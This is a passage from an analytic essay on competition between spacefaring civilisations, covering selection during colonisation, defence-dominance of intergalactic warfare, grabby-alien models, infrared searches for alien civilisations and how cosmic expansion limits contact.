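A single difficult journey can also determine which types of traveller arrive. Shine and colleagues suggest that animals on different islands may resemble one another because only a certain type survived the crossing, even if they did not adapt to island life afterwards. Colonists who fly directly to another galaxy could be selected in a similar way, without a long series of generations, because they would all descend from whoever was willing and able to go. Shine and colleagues also guess that the first people to cross oceans were unusually adaptable and cooperated well within their groups, so the type that succeeds need not be ruthless.

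### Farmers and foragers

Unlike toads, people can foresee the results of competition and make agreements to limit it, so human history is in one way a better guide. Assadi's main example of an unchosen future is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than foragers, so their numbers grew, and when the two fought over land the farmers tended to win. Over thousands of years, foragers had to move away, take up farming or die. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than foragers, which is why the geographer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody had chosen it for humanity. Even if some Stone Age people understood what was happening, they had no means of reaching a worldwide agreement.

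He offers this only as a plausible reading of the evidence. Individual choices could have driven part of the change, since a family in a crowded valley might well have preferred farming to going hungry. That would not undermine his point, because other people's farming had caused the crowding.

Foragers who became farmers could keep their gods and perhaps their language, but not their way of life. They could not easily go back, because once farming had raised a valley's population above what wild food could support, a return to foraging would have meant famine. This is a problem for Shulman's plan to race first and enjoy life later, which works only if a civilisation can stop doing what it did to win. A colony that launched its probes and otherwise stayed small could probably stop, but one that had filled its star system with billions of workers designed only to build probes could not easily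 do so, like the farmers.

Modern history gives more reason for optimism. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although this probably makes them less competitive. He also notes that some constitutions and religious practices have lasted for centuries without obviously giving anyone a competitive advantage. But technology now changes so fast that an institution that suits one period may be useless in the next, before selection can spread it. Hanson assumes that his colonists' technology has stopped improving, which would give selection more time to work, so the last two centuries may be a poor guide to them.

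A few foragers escaped because farmers did not reach them. The people of the Andaman Islands, in the Bay of Bengal, mostly kept their way of life until Britain founded a lasting penal colony there in 1858. Settlers and their diseases then destroyed most of the groups they met. On North Sentinel Island, one group still lives by foraging and drives visitors away. It is now protected mainly by the Indian government's ban on visits, since the island is only a short voyage from the regional capital and arrows would not stop a modern navy.

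The sea protected the Andamanese only until a stronger power had both the ships and a reason to come. Better ships made the crossing easier, but a craft from Andromeda will always need at least about 2.5 million years to reach the Milky Way, however good its engines. Distance between galaxies could therefore protect a peaceful civilisation for much longer than the sea protected any islanders. But it would not preserve the civilisation's share of the universe. North Sentinel's foragers have kept their island, while farming peoples have taken nearly everywhere else.

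## War between galaxies under known physics

Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, analyses a war in which Andromeda attacks an equally advanced Milky Way. He concludes that the war would be defence-dominant, meaning that holding territory would take far fewer resources than capturing it. A prepared defender would suffer losses but almost certainly survive, and the attacker would use more resources than it could hope to gain.

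### Beams aimed at the past

The fastest weapon is light. Millidge expects an advanced civilisation to be able to power a laser with a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors that captures most of a star's output. Intergalactic space is so empty that it would absorb hardly any of the light. The defender would get no warning, because no signal can travel faster than the beam.

He puts the combined power of a galaxy's beams at about $10^{35}$ watts and claims that this could vaporise Earth in 10 microseconds, which Wiblin repeats as "a few microseconds". But pulling Earth apart takes about $2\times10^{32}$ joules, so beams of that power would take about 2 milliseconds. A galaxy of 100 billion Suns emits about $4\times10^{37}$ watts, and a beam that used all of it would take about 5 microseconds.

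Focusing the beam is harder than Millidge suggests. He wants to hit a spot a few hundred kilometres across, using an array of lasers thousands of kilometres wide. But light spreads out as it travels. If the wavelength is $\lambda$, the distance $L$ and the width of the array $D$, the spot has a radius of about

$$1.22\,\frac{\lambda L}{D}.$$

An array 5,000 kilometres wide in Andromeda, using infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre, would light up a spot nearly 6 million kilometres in radius. Only about a millionth of the light would hit Earth, which would take about half an hour to vaporise. Shrinking the spot's radius to 300 kilometres would require an array about 100 million kilometres wide, or two thirds of the distance from Earth to the Sun.

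An unsigned critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, puts the necessary width at least a thousand times higher, but it uses the formula above, which gives the smaller figure. A civilisation that can build a Dyson sphere could presumably build the array around the same star. The critique also objects that lasers spread across a galaxy cannot coordinate during a battle. But the attacker could set a timetable for them long in advance, which is all the coordination a surprise attack needs.

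The beam's main weakness is that its targeting information is 5 million years old when the beam arrives. This matters little for stars, which move predictably, but it matters for a habitat that changes course at random. If the habitat changes its velocity by up to 1 kilometre per second in a direction that nobody in Andromeda can predict, it could be anywhere within about 17 light years of where it would otherwise have been, ignoring the pull of nearby stars. An attacker searching that region with a 300-kilometre beam, at a thousand shots a second, would need about 9 trillion years. If the attacker widened the beam to cover the whole region, each square metre would receive 1.3 watts, about a thousandth of the strength of sunlight on Earth.

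### Projectiles that steer

A relativistic kill vehicle is a projectile that travels at close to the speed of light and needs no explosive. It has sensors and small thrusters, so it can correct its aim on the way. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, calculates that 1,000 kilograms at 99% of light speed carries as much energy as 131 billion tonnes of TNT, about 20 times the world's nuclear arsenal. Millidge imagines such projectiles surveying the Milky Way during the last tens of thousands of years of their flight and picking out individual habitats.

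But a projectile always arrives later than the light that reveals it. The defender's warning time depends on the projectile's speed and on where the defender first detects it.

| Where the defender first detects the projectile | Warning at 90% of light speed | At 99% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch in Andromeda | 280,000 years | 25,000 years | 2,500 years |
| 100,000 light years away | 11,000 years | 1,000 years | 100 years |
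| 1,000 light years away | 111 years | 10 years | 1 year |
| 4 light hours away, roughly as far as Neptune | 27 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 14 seconds |

Attackers would therefore try to hide their projectiles by keeping them cold and dark. Defenders could post sensors hundreds of thousands of light years out, and scatter dust along the likely routes to damage the projectiles and make them glow. Millidge thinks defenders would have the advantage, since very few natural objects between galaxies are as large and fast as the projectiles, but he doesn't regard this as guaranteed.

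Once the defender has found a projectile, it only needs to deflect it. A laser can boil material off one side, which pushes the projectile off course like a small rocket. Space is so empty that a projectile that misses its target will probably hit nothing.

The critique denies that this takes little energy. In its example, a billion-kilogram projectile is one light hour away and travelling at 90% of the speed of light, so the defender has 4,000 seconds to shift it sideways by 100 kilometres. The critique estimates that this would take about $10^{20}$ joules, while launching the projectile takes more than $10^{26}$ joules, about a million times as much. The estimate overlooks the time light takes to travel between the projectile and the defender. When light from the projectile reaches the defender, impact is 400 seconds away, and when the defender's laser beam reaches the projectile, 210 seconds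 remain. The laser then has to push 19 times as hard, but the launch still takes about 60,000 times as much energy as the deflection.

These ratios leave out missed shots and the resources needed to build lasers everywhere an attack might come. An attacker could also split each projectile into a swarm of small warheads that dodge at random. The warheads would have limited fuel for dodging, but the lasers could keep firing as long as their star shone.

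### Fleets that have to stop

Beams and projectiles can wreck a galaxy but not occupy it, so an attacker that wants territory needs ships that slow down when they arrive. A ship that brakes from 99% of light speed with a perfect rocket must start out with 14 times the mass of its payload, like the settlers' probes. Its exhaust would point at the defender while it braked, which Millidge expects to take thousands of years. A magnetic sail would need no fuel, as noted in the critique, but its interaction with the gas that slowed it would also make it detectable. The invaders would then face a civilisation with all its industry nearby, while their own supplies would be millions of years away.

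Millidge therefore expects attackers to wait until bombardment has broken up the defender's sensor network, then send small self-replicating probes to settle in the ruins. Any that established themselves could build their own beams and aim them using information only hundreds or thousands of years old. This looks like the attacker's best chance of winning. To prevent it, the defender would have to watch its interior as closely as its borders, even while under fire.

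The attacker would have to carry on for 5 million years before it could see what its first beams had done.

### What safety costs

A civilisation has these advantages only if it has prepared for war. Millidge advises it to stop clustering around stars. It should extract their hydrogen, distribute it among billions of habitats as fuel and move large structures every few thousand years. Anything that can't move, such as machinery that draws energy from the black hole at the galaxy's centre, should be expendable. Spare factories should stay switched off in obscure orbits, so that an enemy mapping the galaxy doesn't notice them.

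Habitats use fuel whenever they change course, and Millidge expects burning hydrogen in them to be less efficient than collecting starlight with Dyson spheres. The effect on thinking might be a bigger disadvantage. The parts of a mind have to be close together to exchange signals quickly, so a civilisation that spreads out has to do without its largest and fastest minds. Beams arrive without warning, so it can't wait for a threat to appear before spreading out. It would have to stay spread out for as long as it had a neighbour it didn't trust, even if nobody ever attacked.

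According to the critique, scattered habitats also give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones. The heat would help an approaching projectile find them, but it would not help aim a beam, because it shows only where a habitat used to be. The critique has a stronger objection to Millidge's suggestion that a defender could hide vital machinery behind a black hole. The hole's gravity would bend light around it and could concentrate the beam on whatever was behind it.

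### Who might attack anyway

Millidge doesn't estimate the total resources a war would consume, and that total alone might not deter an attacker. Suppose Andromeda devoted a tenth of its output to the war for 100 million years, equivalent to 10 million years of its entire output. If victory gave it a galaxy of equal size for 10 billion years, the war would be worth fighting at any chance of success above one in a thousand. So Millidge's claim that war would be irrational holds only if a prepared defender is almost unbeatable, or can retaliate severely or ruin its galaxy before losing it.

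Some civilisations might attack regardless of the resources they would lose. One that hated its neighbour's ideology could keep up a siege indefinitely, and Millidge thinks this might take only a small share of its energy. Wiblin replies that if such a civilisation had a concrete aim, such as ending a practice it found abhorrent, it could probably achieve this with fewer resources by negotiating. Both expect a mind that cared only about making paperclips, a stock example of an AI with an alien goal, not to invade, since an invasion would use up more material than it gained.

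Millidge also makes an exception for a young civilisation that still has most of its industry around stars, which a surprise attack could destroy with few resources. But an attacker in another galaxy would have to hit the civilisation while it was still at that stage. If an attacker in Andromeda fired as soon as it saw the first signs of industry in the Milky Way, the beam would arrive 5 million years after that industry began. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) estimates that humans took about 10,000 years to go from hunting and gathering to launching the Voyager probes. An attacker would therefore need a victim that left itself vulnerable for millions of years, or would have to destroy living planets before industry developed on them.

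The same paper describes a traveller with a stronger motive to strike early. The crew of a ship approaching Earth with a $\gamma$ of 10,000 would see the whole history of civilisation pass in less than a year. Rivals could appear ahead of them with almost no warning, so the crew might hide, or send out probes to destroy potential rivals in advance.

Distance also gives much less protection within a galaxy. An attacker ten light years away, instead of 2.5 million, has to search an area about 60 billion times smaller to hit a dodging habitat. The defender has less warning of incoming projectiles, which are also harder to pick out among the other objects in a galaxy. Millidge thinks the defender would still have a small advantage at this range.

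Earth will be in a predictable place for billions of years, so Millidge wants a sensible fraction of civilisation to move into free-flying habitats as an "immediately important" backup. Wiblin sees less urgency because he considers an attack in the next 1,000 years very unlikely, given that none has come in the past billion years. He thinks people could almost certainly have backups in random orbits around the Sun by then.

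### Weapons that need no aiming

One listener to Wiblin's episode objected that imagining an immensely advanced civilisation with ships, lasers and bullets is like the early idea that aeroplanes would be boats in the sky. The comparison is fair, but a better laser or a quieter missile would make little difference, because the argument rests mostly on the speed of light. A weapon that didn't have to find its target would be a much greater problem for the defender.

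Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, describes a possible weapon of this kind. The vacuum of space may not be in its most stable state. If it isn't, concentrating enough energy in a small volume might tip it into a more stable one. A bubble of the new state would then expand and destroy all matter in its path. Because it would expand at the speed of light, no habitat could detect it before it arrived or escape it.

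Stone gives a 50% chance that such "vacuum decay" is possible. Lukas Finnveden replied that this survey figure is for whether it could happen in principle, and that respondents thought it much less likely that anyone could cause it. Stone was more persuaded by a respondent who argued that sufficiently advanced technology can bring about anything that physics permits. Finnveden countered that physicists can predict how a black hole of $10^{100}$ kilograms would behave, but nobody could make one, because the observable universe contains only about $10^{53}$ kilograms.

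Vacuum decay would be useless for conquest because it would destroy the territory and kill whoever started it. Stone thinks someone who wanted to end terrible suffering across a galaxy would be the most likely to start it. The danger would therefore grow with the number of independent powers, even if most of them were peaceful.

The philosopher Toby Ord illustrated this in reply to Stone. Suppose each settled planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. Extra planets make civilisation safer at first, because survivors can resettle the ones that fail. With six planets, the risk of losing everything is about 7 in a million per century. After that, each new planet raises the risk, which reaches 63% with a million planets. Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, but with any numbers above zero, adding planets would eventually raise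 the risk.

Stone also argued more generally that attack has the advantage. Countries took thousands of years to build, and nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. Self-replicating probes might likewise study a galaxy's defences and redesign themselves to overcome them. But nuclear missiles are so effective because cities can't move and have less than an hour's warning, whereas habitats in another galaxy can move and usually have far longer. Defenders could also use a galaxy's industry to redesign their own weapons. Finnveden put the chance that attack has the advantage at under 50%, mainly because targets can move unpredictably. Stone acknowledged holding a minority view and now expects defence to win an ordinary war, but still worries about vacuum decay.

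### Striking first in front of witnesses

An attacker also has to consider civilisations other than its victim. Korhonen compares interstellar war with the Cold War, when some American planners wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had enough nuclear weapons to be a serious threat. They reasoned that an inevitable war would be less destructive if it came early. Fear of retaliation was one reason this argument failed. Korhonen expects the same fear to deter attacks between stars, because an attacker can't be sure of killing everyone, and any survivors or witnesses would become enemies. He adds that retaliation needn't be quick when weapons take decades or centuries to arrive, so nobody has to keep forces on dangerously high alert.

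In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) calculates how much an unseen third party could matter. In one example, a civilisation has found a neighbour that will attack it in every round after the first. The civilisation has a 90% chance of surviving other dangers each round, each attack has a 99% chance of destroying it, and its own strike has a 90% chance of removing the neighbour. If there is no third party, the civilisation will be alive at the start of an average of 2.63 out of three rounds if it strikes, and 1.91 if it does nothing.

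But an unseen civilisation might punish whoever strikes first, or help whoever doesn't. For a potential attacker that looks two rounds ahead, striking is sure to remain the better choice only if the chance of such involvement is below 44.5%. For one that looks 200 rounds ahead, the limit falls to 3.9%. Above the limit, striking might still be the best choice, depending on what the third party would do. Dam's mathematics therefore makes the case for striking first fragile, along with the case for leaving a neighbour alone.

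### A stronger reason to arrive first

If defence is as strong as Millidge thinks, few civilisations will lose a galaxy they have fully settled. This makes it more important to get there first. Suppose two civilisations are racing for an empty galaxy worth $V$, and the one that arrives second has a probability $q$ of evicting the first. Ignoring the cost of fighting, arriving first is worth $(1-q)V$ and arriving second is worth $qV$. Winning the race therefore adds

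$$(1-2q)V.$$

If $q$, the chance that a later arrival evicts the first, is a quarter, arriving first gains a civilisation half a galaxy on average. If eviction is impossible, it gains a whole galaxy, so both sides have twice as much reason to spend resources on speed. Strong defence may therefore end wars over settled galaxies but intensify the race to reach unsettled ones.

Reaching a galaxy first does not guarantee holding it. A slightly faster craft might reach Andromeda 26,000 years before its rival, but its descendants would need at least 100,000 years to settle a galaxy as wide as the Milky Way. The slower side would therefore arrive while most of the stars were still unsettled. Both sides would then have bases in the same galaxy, close enough that defence would have only a small advantage. Millidge expects short wars in galaxies that two groups of colonists reach at about the same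 time. Wars over galaxies might therefore be most common soon after the first landings.

The decisive competition might also happen much earlier. In a discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, one commenter guessed that economic growth could let one power dominate everyone else on Earth before it went into space. Any rivals it met there would then have to come from elsewhere.

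### Defenders without superintelligence

Millidge assumes mature AI runs both galaxies. Most of his argument would still hold if neither side had superintelligence, because the speed of light would be the same and invaders would still have to brake. He thinks even today's engineers could write software to guide a projectile to a moving habitat. Aiming a laser at the projectile is a similar task. Two civilisations with good automation and minds of roughly human ability could probably fight this war, and the defender would probably survive it.

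The result is less secure if only the attacker has a superintelligence. According to the critique, Millidge's argument is circular because he assumes evenly matched galaxies, when real rivals would usually be unequal. This objection is too strong for unequal resources, because if launching a large projectile takes 60,000 times as much energy as deflecting it, an attacker might need tens of thousands of galaxies to wear down a prepared defender by bombardment alone.

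Unequal intelligence is harder to dismiss, because a superintelligence might win without bombardment, by sending messages that contained hostile software or ideas that turned the defenders against one another. Millidge mostly sets these attacks aside. He argues that cryptography favours the defender when the two sides are evenly matched, and he assumes that the defenders are a fairly unified AI civilisation with constant error correction. A civilisation of ordinary minds facing a much cleverer enemy would have neither the cryptographic advantage nor that unity and error correction.

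A galaxy could struggle to stay united even without outside interference. Billions of habitats would have to keep moving and maintain their sensors for millions of years, although an attack might never come. Each would benefit from the others' lasers whether or not it contributed, and each could threaten its neighbours at close range. Scattering to protect itself from Andromeda would make the Milky Way harder to govern. If its government failed, the resulting war would be between neighbouring habitats and stars, at the short distances where the defender has the least advantage.

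## What astronomy says about rivals and their isolation

Competition between galaxies requires civilisations in more than one of them, and nobody has found a civilisation beyond Earth. Estimates of how many rivals exist therefore have to start from the facts that humanity has appeared by now and that the sky shows no obvious signs of alien engineering. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) used these facts in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* to model civilisations that expand between galaxies.

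### Grabby civilisations

The model concerns "grabby" civilisations, which spread in every direction at one steady speed and stop expanding only where they meet one another. They visibly change the space they hold and prevent civilisations like humanity's from arising there. The model has three parameters: how steeply the chance of such a civilisation appearing rises with time, how common they are, and how fast they expand.

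The steepness comes from the idea that life must pass several "hard steps", developments so unlikely that each would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing $n$ of them within a time $T$ is proportional to $T^n$. On the rare planets where evolution completes them all, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, so the gaps in Earth's history help to estimate $n$. Earth will have been habitable for about 5.4 billion years by the time it can no longer support complex life, so the expected gap is $5.4/(n+1)$ billion years. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests that $n$ is 12.5. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests 3.9. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle value and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

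"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Quietness" estimates how common grabby civilisations are by treating today's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as a random draw from the dates on which such civilisations begin. This method requires humanity to have some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years, even if it never does.

The speed comes from the empty sky. Leave cosmic expansion aside, and suppose that a civilisation began to spread $b$ years ago at speed $s$. Astronomers on Earth can see it if it started within $b$ light years, but it has already arrived if it started within $bs/c$ light years, where $c$ is the speed of light. The share of visible starting points from which it has not yet arrived is therefore

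$$1-\left(\frac{s}{c}\right)^3.$$

Suppose a civilisation began expanding somewhere in our past light cone, the region of space and time whose light could have reached us by now. The share of that region from which we would see the civilisation before it reached us is 87.5% if it expands at half the speed of light, 27% at 90% and 3% at 99%. Slow civilisations would be easy to see, and most would look much larger than the full moon. Since astronomers see none, Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations, if they exist, expand at more than half the speed of light.

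With these estimates, grabby civilisations already hold 40–50% of the universe. Each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humanity's descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. At the model's density of galaxies, such a territory has a radius of about 230 million to 1.5 billion light years, or roughly 90 to 600 times the distance to Andromeda.

The model implies about one grabby civilisation per million average galaxies. A galaxy as large as the Milky Way counts as about a thousand average ones, so Andromeda has around a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing its own. If an independent power ever holds Andromeda, its founders are more likely to have come from the Milky Way than to have evolved there.

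Distant rivals would also limit how many generations of colonisers could compete. A relay of probes that stopped every 2.5 million light years would make between 90 and 600 stops before it met a neighbour. With one generation per stop, that is too few for a type of coloniser with a 1% advantage to grow from one in a million to half the population.

The model does not cover what happens after civilisations meet. Hanson and colleagues allow that neighbours might fight or keep peaceful borders. They assume that everyone stops and keeps what they hold only so that they can count galaxies. Their case for steady, fast expansion also relies partly on competition having favoured colonisers throughout Earth's history, so the model is not independent evidence that selection would operate in space.

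### Is humanity early?

Hanson and colleagues offer their model as an explanation for why humanity appeared so early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them 2,000 times as long. If $n$ is 6, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing a civilisation. Over 99% of advanced life should then appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Grabby civilisations would explain humanity's early arrival, because they would leave no free space for others to evolve in much later.

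A simpler explanation is that planets around small, long-lived stars are poor places for life. Many of them always keep one side facing the star or are hit by violent flares. If no planet stays habitable for longer than 10 billion years and $n$ is 6, humanity falls within about the first tenth of civilisations, which is not very surprising. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes advanced life can arise only in much the same way as it did on Earth. Ocean-covered planets, for instance, would avoid most of these problems.

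Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, reports that Mills and colleagues (2025) have forcefully challenged the idea of hard steps, and he thinks this weakens the model's impact. With fewer hard steps, humanity would look less early and there would be less to explain.

The puzzle also assumes that humanity should expect to be typical of all civilisations, including those that have not yet appeared. But even if no civilisation ever expanded, a few would be the first to arise, and they would find themselves surprisingly early. Philosophers have not settled how one should reason from one's own existence, so it is unclear whether that surprise would be evidence of anything.

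*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) argues that if grabby civilisations have filled most of the universe, humanity lives in one of the few untouched regions, which is hard to reconcile with the cosmological principle that the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales. Astronomers can test this objection, unlike the others, by looking for filled regions far away.

Kipping proposes a model without hard steps. Every galaxy has the same small chance $\lambda$ per billion years of starting an "infection", by which he means anything that spreads between galaxies and leaves them unable to produce observers like humans. Suppose infections could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. They would have filled half the universe by now if one galaxy in a million had ever started one. At almost the speed of light, one in a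 billion would be enough. The filled fraction is

$$f=1-e^{-k\lambda},$$

where $k$ depends on the speed and the starting date.

Humanity exists in an unfilled region, which suggests that $\lambda$ is tiny, though it could also be zero or merely small. Kipping considers the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to hypotheses under which more observers exist. With a higher $\lambda$, more civilisations arise but less room remains for them, so the weight is proportional to $\lambda e^{-k\lambda}$. It is greatest when $f$ is about 63%, not far from the 40–50% of the 2021 model.

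The agreement is weaker than it looks. If we start by treating every order of magnitude of $\lambda$ as equally likely, this weighting makes every value of $f$ between 0 and 100% equally probable. There would then be a 95% chance that infections had filled at least 5% of the universe, but no reason to prefer any particular figure above that. Kipping also describes an alternative rule, under which we reason as if we were randomly chosen from the observers who exist. Under that rule, humanity's survival is almost no evidence about $f$. Distant rivals are therefore a reasonable guess, but nobody has good grounds for a specific number.

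### Looking for warm galaxies

A civilisation that used a galaxy's starlight would have to give off that energy as waste heat, mostly as infrared light. Its galaxy would look unusually dim in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared. But dust has much the same effect, because it absorbs starlight and warms up.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014), an early paper in the main series of searches, found that few if any galaxies detected by the WISE space telescope gave off more than 40% of their starlight as waste heat. Griffith and colleagues (2015) then searched about 100,000 objects in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, but still had 50 unusually bright galaxies to vet.

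Radio telescopes can help vet candidates, because ordinary galaxies that are bright in the infrared are usually bright at radio wavelengths too. *The application of the Mid-IR radio correlation to the Ĝ sample* (2015) proposes using this correlation to remove false alarms. *Searching for Kardashev Type III civilisations from High q-Value Sources* (Chen and Garrett, 2021) applied the same idea to a radio survey and discussed four odd sources. It treated two as potential hosts of a galactic civilisation, mainly because astronomers knew little about them.

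The most careful search so far is by Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*. They used the brightness of 129 nearby galaxies in 24 bands to model each galaxy's stars, dust and central black hole, and tested whether adding waste heat from a swarm of starlight collectors improved the fit. To test the method, they made 11 copies of each galaxy's data with simulated swarms that captured between none and half of the starlight. In galaxies that were forming few stars, they could detect swarms that captured as little as 4–5%. They could explain the data from all the real galaxies without a swarm.

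Curtis and colleagues also describe two larger surveys. Lacki (2016) looked for galaxies completely enclosed by very cold screens, and Huang and colleagues (2026) set an upper limit on waste heat by treating all of a galaxy's infrared light as possibly artificial. Huang and colleagues left out the galaxies whose infrared light is hardest to explain, so they could have excluded a real civilisation.

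| Search | Galaxies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues | About 100,000 objects | None turns more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat |
| Lacki | About 3 million | None completely enclosed |
| Huang and colleagues | About 20,000 | Waste heat capped at 1.7–2.9% of a Milky Way's starlight |
| Curtis and colleagues | 129 | Fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms that capture a quarter of their starlight |

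These results make it unlikely that many galaxies contain civilisations that use much of their starlight. They are much weaker evidence about the 2021 model, which already takes an empty sky into account. If frontiers travel at nearly the speed of light, a search of nearby galaxies should find nothing until shortly before a frontier arrives. Distant galaxies are also poor evidence about the present. Lacki's survey could detect galaxies like the Milky Way up to about 2.3 billion light years away, and a fast civilisation could have taken over many of them since the light we see left them.

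*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes the assumption that expansion would be visible, and argues that the 2021 model mainly limits how common expanding civilisations are. Both the most patient and the most hurried civilisations might leave galaxies looking natural. Patient ones would save their energy for a colder universe, while the racers in Hanson's 1998 model would move on before building anything large.

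Fear of rivals would give civilisations another reason to stay hidden. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) describes how a civilisation could delay visible work in each galaxy until the light from it could no longer overtake the expanding frontier. Nobody outside would then see the civilisation coming. The delay might waste little, since stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. An empty sky is therefore compatible with both fierce competition and no competitors.

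A border between two civilisations would be much better evidence. Hanson and colleagues suggest that if grabby civilisations change their galaxies only subtly, astronomers might see the edges of their territories as long circular arcs in the sky. If two civilisations stopped where they met, their starting dates and speeds would determine the border's position. A border somewhere else would suggest that one side had conquered territory or bargained for it.

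### How expansion ends contact

Even a rival that exists may be out of reach. The space between distant galaxies is expanding, so a beam of light covers less and less of the distance between them each year. Let $a(t)$ be the factor by which these distances have grown since today. The furthest that a signal sent at time $t$ can ever get, measured by today's spacing of galaxies, is

$$r(t)=\int_t^\infty\frac{c\,dt'}{a(t')}.$$

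Under the standard model of cosmology, distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. If they already did, light leaving here today could reach galaxies that are now up to $12/\ln 2$, or 17.3, billion light years away. The universe is currently expanding slightly faster than that, so Ord's figure is 16.5 billion. He calls the region within this limit the "affectable universe", which is also the region that craft could reach at almost the speed of light.

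| Distance from Earth, by today's spacing (billion light years) | Galaxies inside | What is possible up to this distance |
|---|---|---|
| 8.25 | 2 billion | A signal sent now can arrive and a reply can return |
| 16.5 | 20 billion | A signal sent now can arrive |
| 33 | Roughly 150 billion | A rival setting out now can reach some galaxy that humans could also reach |
| 46.4 | 400 billion | Light has had time to reach Earth since the Big Bang |

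About seven eighths of the reachable universe lies beyond the first of these distances. A government on Earth could send colonists there but never learn what they had done. A singleton that covered the whole reachable universe would therefore have to rely on the values or rules its colonists took with them, since Earth could not correct them afterwards.

The reachable universe loses about three galaxies a year. This gives little reason to hurry, because a delay of 100 million years would lose only about 2% of the total. A delay of a billion years would lose about 20%, and ten billion years about 80%.

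In roughly 150 billion years, distances between galaxy groups will have grown about 6,000-fold, and light sent out then will only ever reach places that are now within about 3 million light years of its source. By then, no signal will be able to leave the Local Group, the 55 galaxies that gravity holds together around the Milky Way and Andromeda. Other groups will become isolated at about the same time, which will end war, trade and treaties between groups, whatever anyone has decided. Before that happens, neighbouring groups will have time to exchange messages hundreds of times.

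Isolation between groups does not end rivalry within them. The Milky Way and Andromeda will have merged by then, and the dwarf galaxies around them will have joined them by about 450 billion years from now. Any surviving powers will share a single galaxy, where they can exchange messages much faster than the Milky Way and Andromeda can today, but also aim weapons much better. Some stars will burn for trillions of years, so this period could be far longer than the one in which groups can reach each other. Ord expects it to contain most of the lives and most of the computation. For anyone who cares about those totals, peace within each group may therefore matter more than the race between groups.

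All these dates assume that the expansion keeps accelerating, as it will if dark energy keeps a constant density. Ord warns that this is not settled. If the acceleration stopped, groups might never become isolated, in which case distance would not end competition between them.

### One meeting after another

Lukas Finnveden argued that competition returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet, a point Assadi notes but sets aside. Each civilisation may have ended competition at home by forming a world government, but when two meet, no higher authority governs both.

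Assadi's three remedies differ in how well they work when a civilisation meets many rivals. A government covering both sides, or an agreement between them, has to be created again at each meeting. Suppose a civilisation eventually borders on 12 others, and each meeting has a 90% chance of producing a lasting settlement. If the meetings are independent, the chance that all 12 succeed is 28%. Strong defence depends mainly on physics, so if prepared defenders can hold their galaxies at one border, they can probably do so at all of them.

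A country that industrialises early can dominate its neighbours, but two civilisations that meet after each has spent hundreds of millions of years in space may have little left to invent. Neither could then expect a sudden technological lead that would let it absorb the other.

A singleton from Earth would therefore end competition only if no other civilisation was within reach. If the 2021 model is roughly right, the singleton would hold at most about 0.1 per cent of the reachable universe and would be one power among a thousand or more. Colonies founded from Earth could also become rivals long before any contact with aliens, if their values drifted far enough apart.

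Such a singleton might still lose very little by being slower than its neighbours. If it expanded 1% more slowly because it protected worthwhile lives, and its neighbours started at the same time, it would meet them about 0.5% closer to home and end up with about 1.5% less territory. Differences in starting date would matter far more. Once the borders had met, the faster civilisations would have no empty galaxies left to expand into, so selection between civilisations could continue only if some took territory from others.

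## Coordination without a superintelligence

Distance and strong defences might keep rival civilisations apart without any agreement. Where they don't, the rivals would have to end the competition themselves, either by accepting a common government or by making and keeping agreements. People of ordinary intelligence have done both on Earth, but they were close enough to exchange letters.

### Assadi's lower bound

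Assadi arranges his three remedies as a flow chart. Is there a world government? If not, do several powers coordinate strongly with one another? If not, does defence have a strong advantage? Three noes lead to an evolutionary future, which almost nobody would have chosen. Let $E$ stand for that future, $G$ for a world government, $C$ for strong coordination and $D$ for a strong defensive advantage. Then

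$$P(E)\ \ge\ P(\text{no }G)\times P(\text{no }C\mid \text{no }G)\times P(\text{no }D\mid \text{no }G\text{ or }C).$$

Assadi leaves readers to supply the probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance that no world government forms, a 60% chance that coordination then fails too, and a 50% chance that defence offers no way out after that. The bound is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 18%. If there is also a 20% chance that humanity first goes extinct or loses control to AI systems, the figure falls to 14.4%.

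This is only a lower bound because a remedy can exist and still fail. A world government might permit the practices that reshape everybody, or it might rule for a million years and then break up, which would leave most of Earth's habitable future to its competing successors. If an evolutionary future has a 25% chance even when one of the remedies exists, the total in the example is 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.25, or 38.5%.

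The bound also assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three remedies are missing. Assadi finds it difficult to see what else could prevent one, but competition might happen to favour what people wanted anyway, and between galaxies there might be too few generations for selection to change anyone much. If missing all three led to an evolutionary future only half the time, this route would contribute 9%, and the true probability could be lower than 18%. The formula may therefore give no bound for civilisations that spread by direct flights from galaxy to galaxy.

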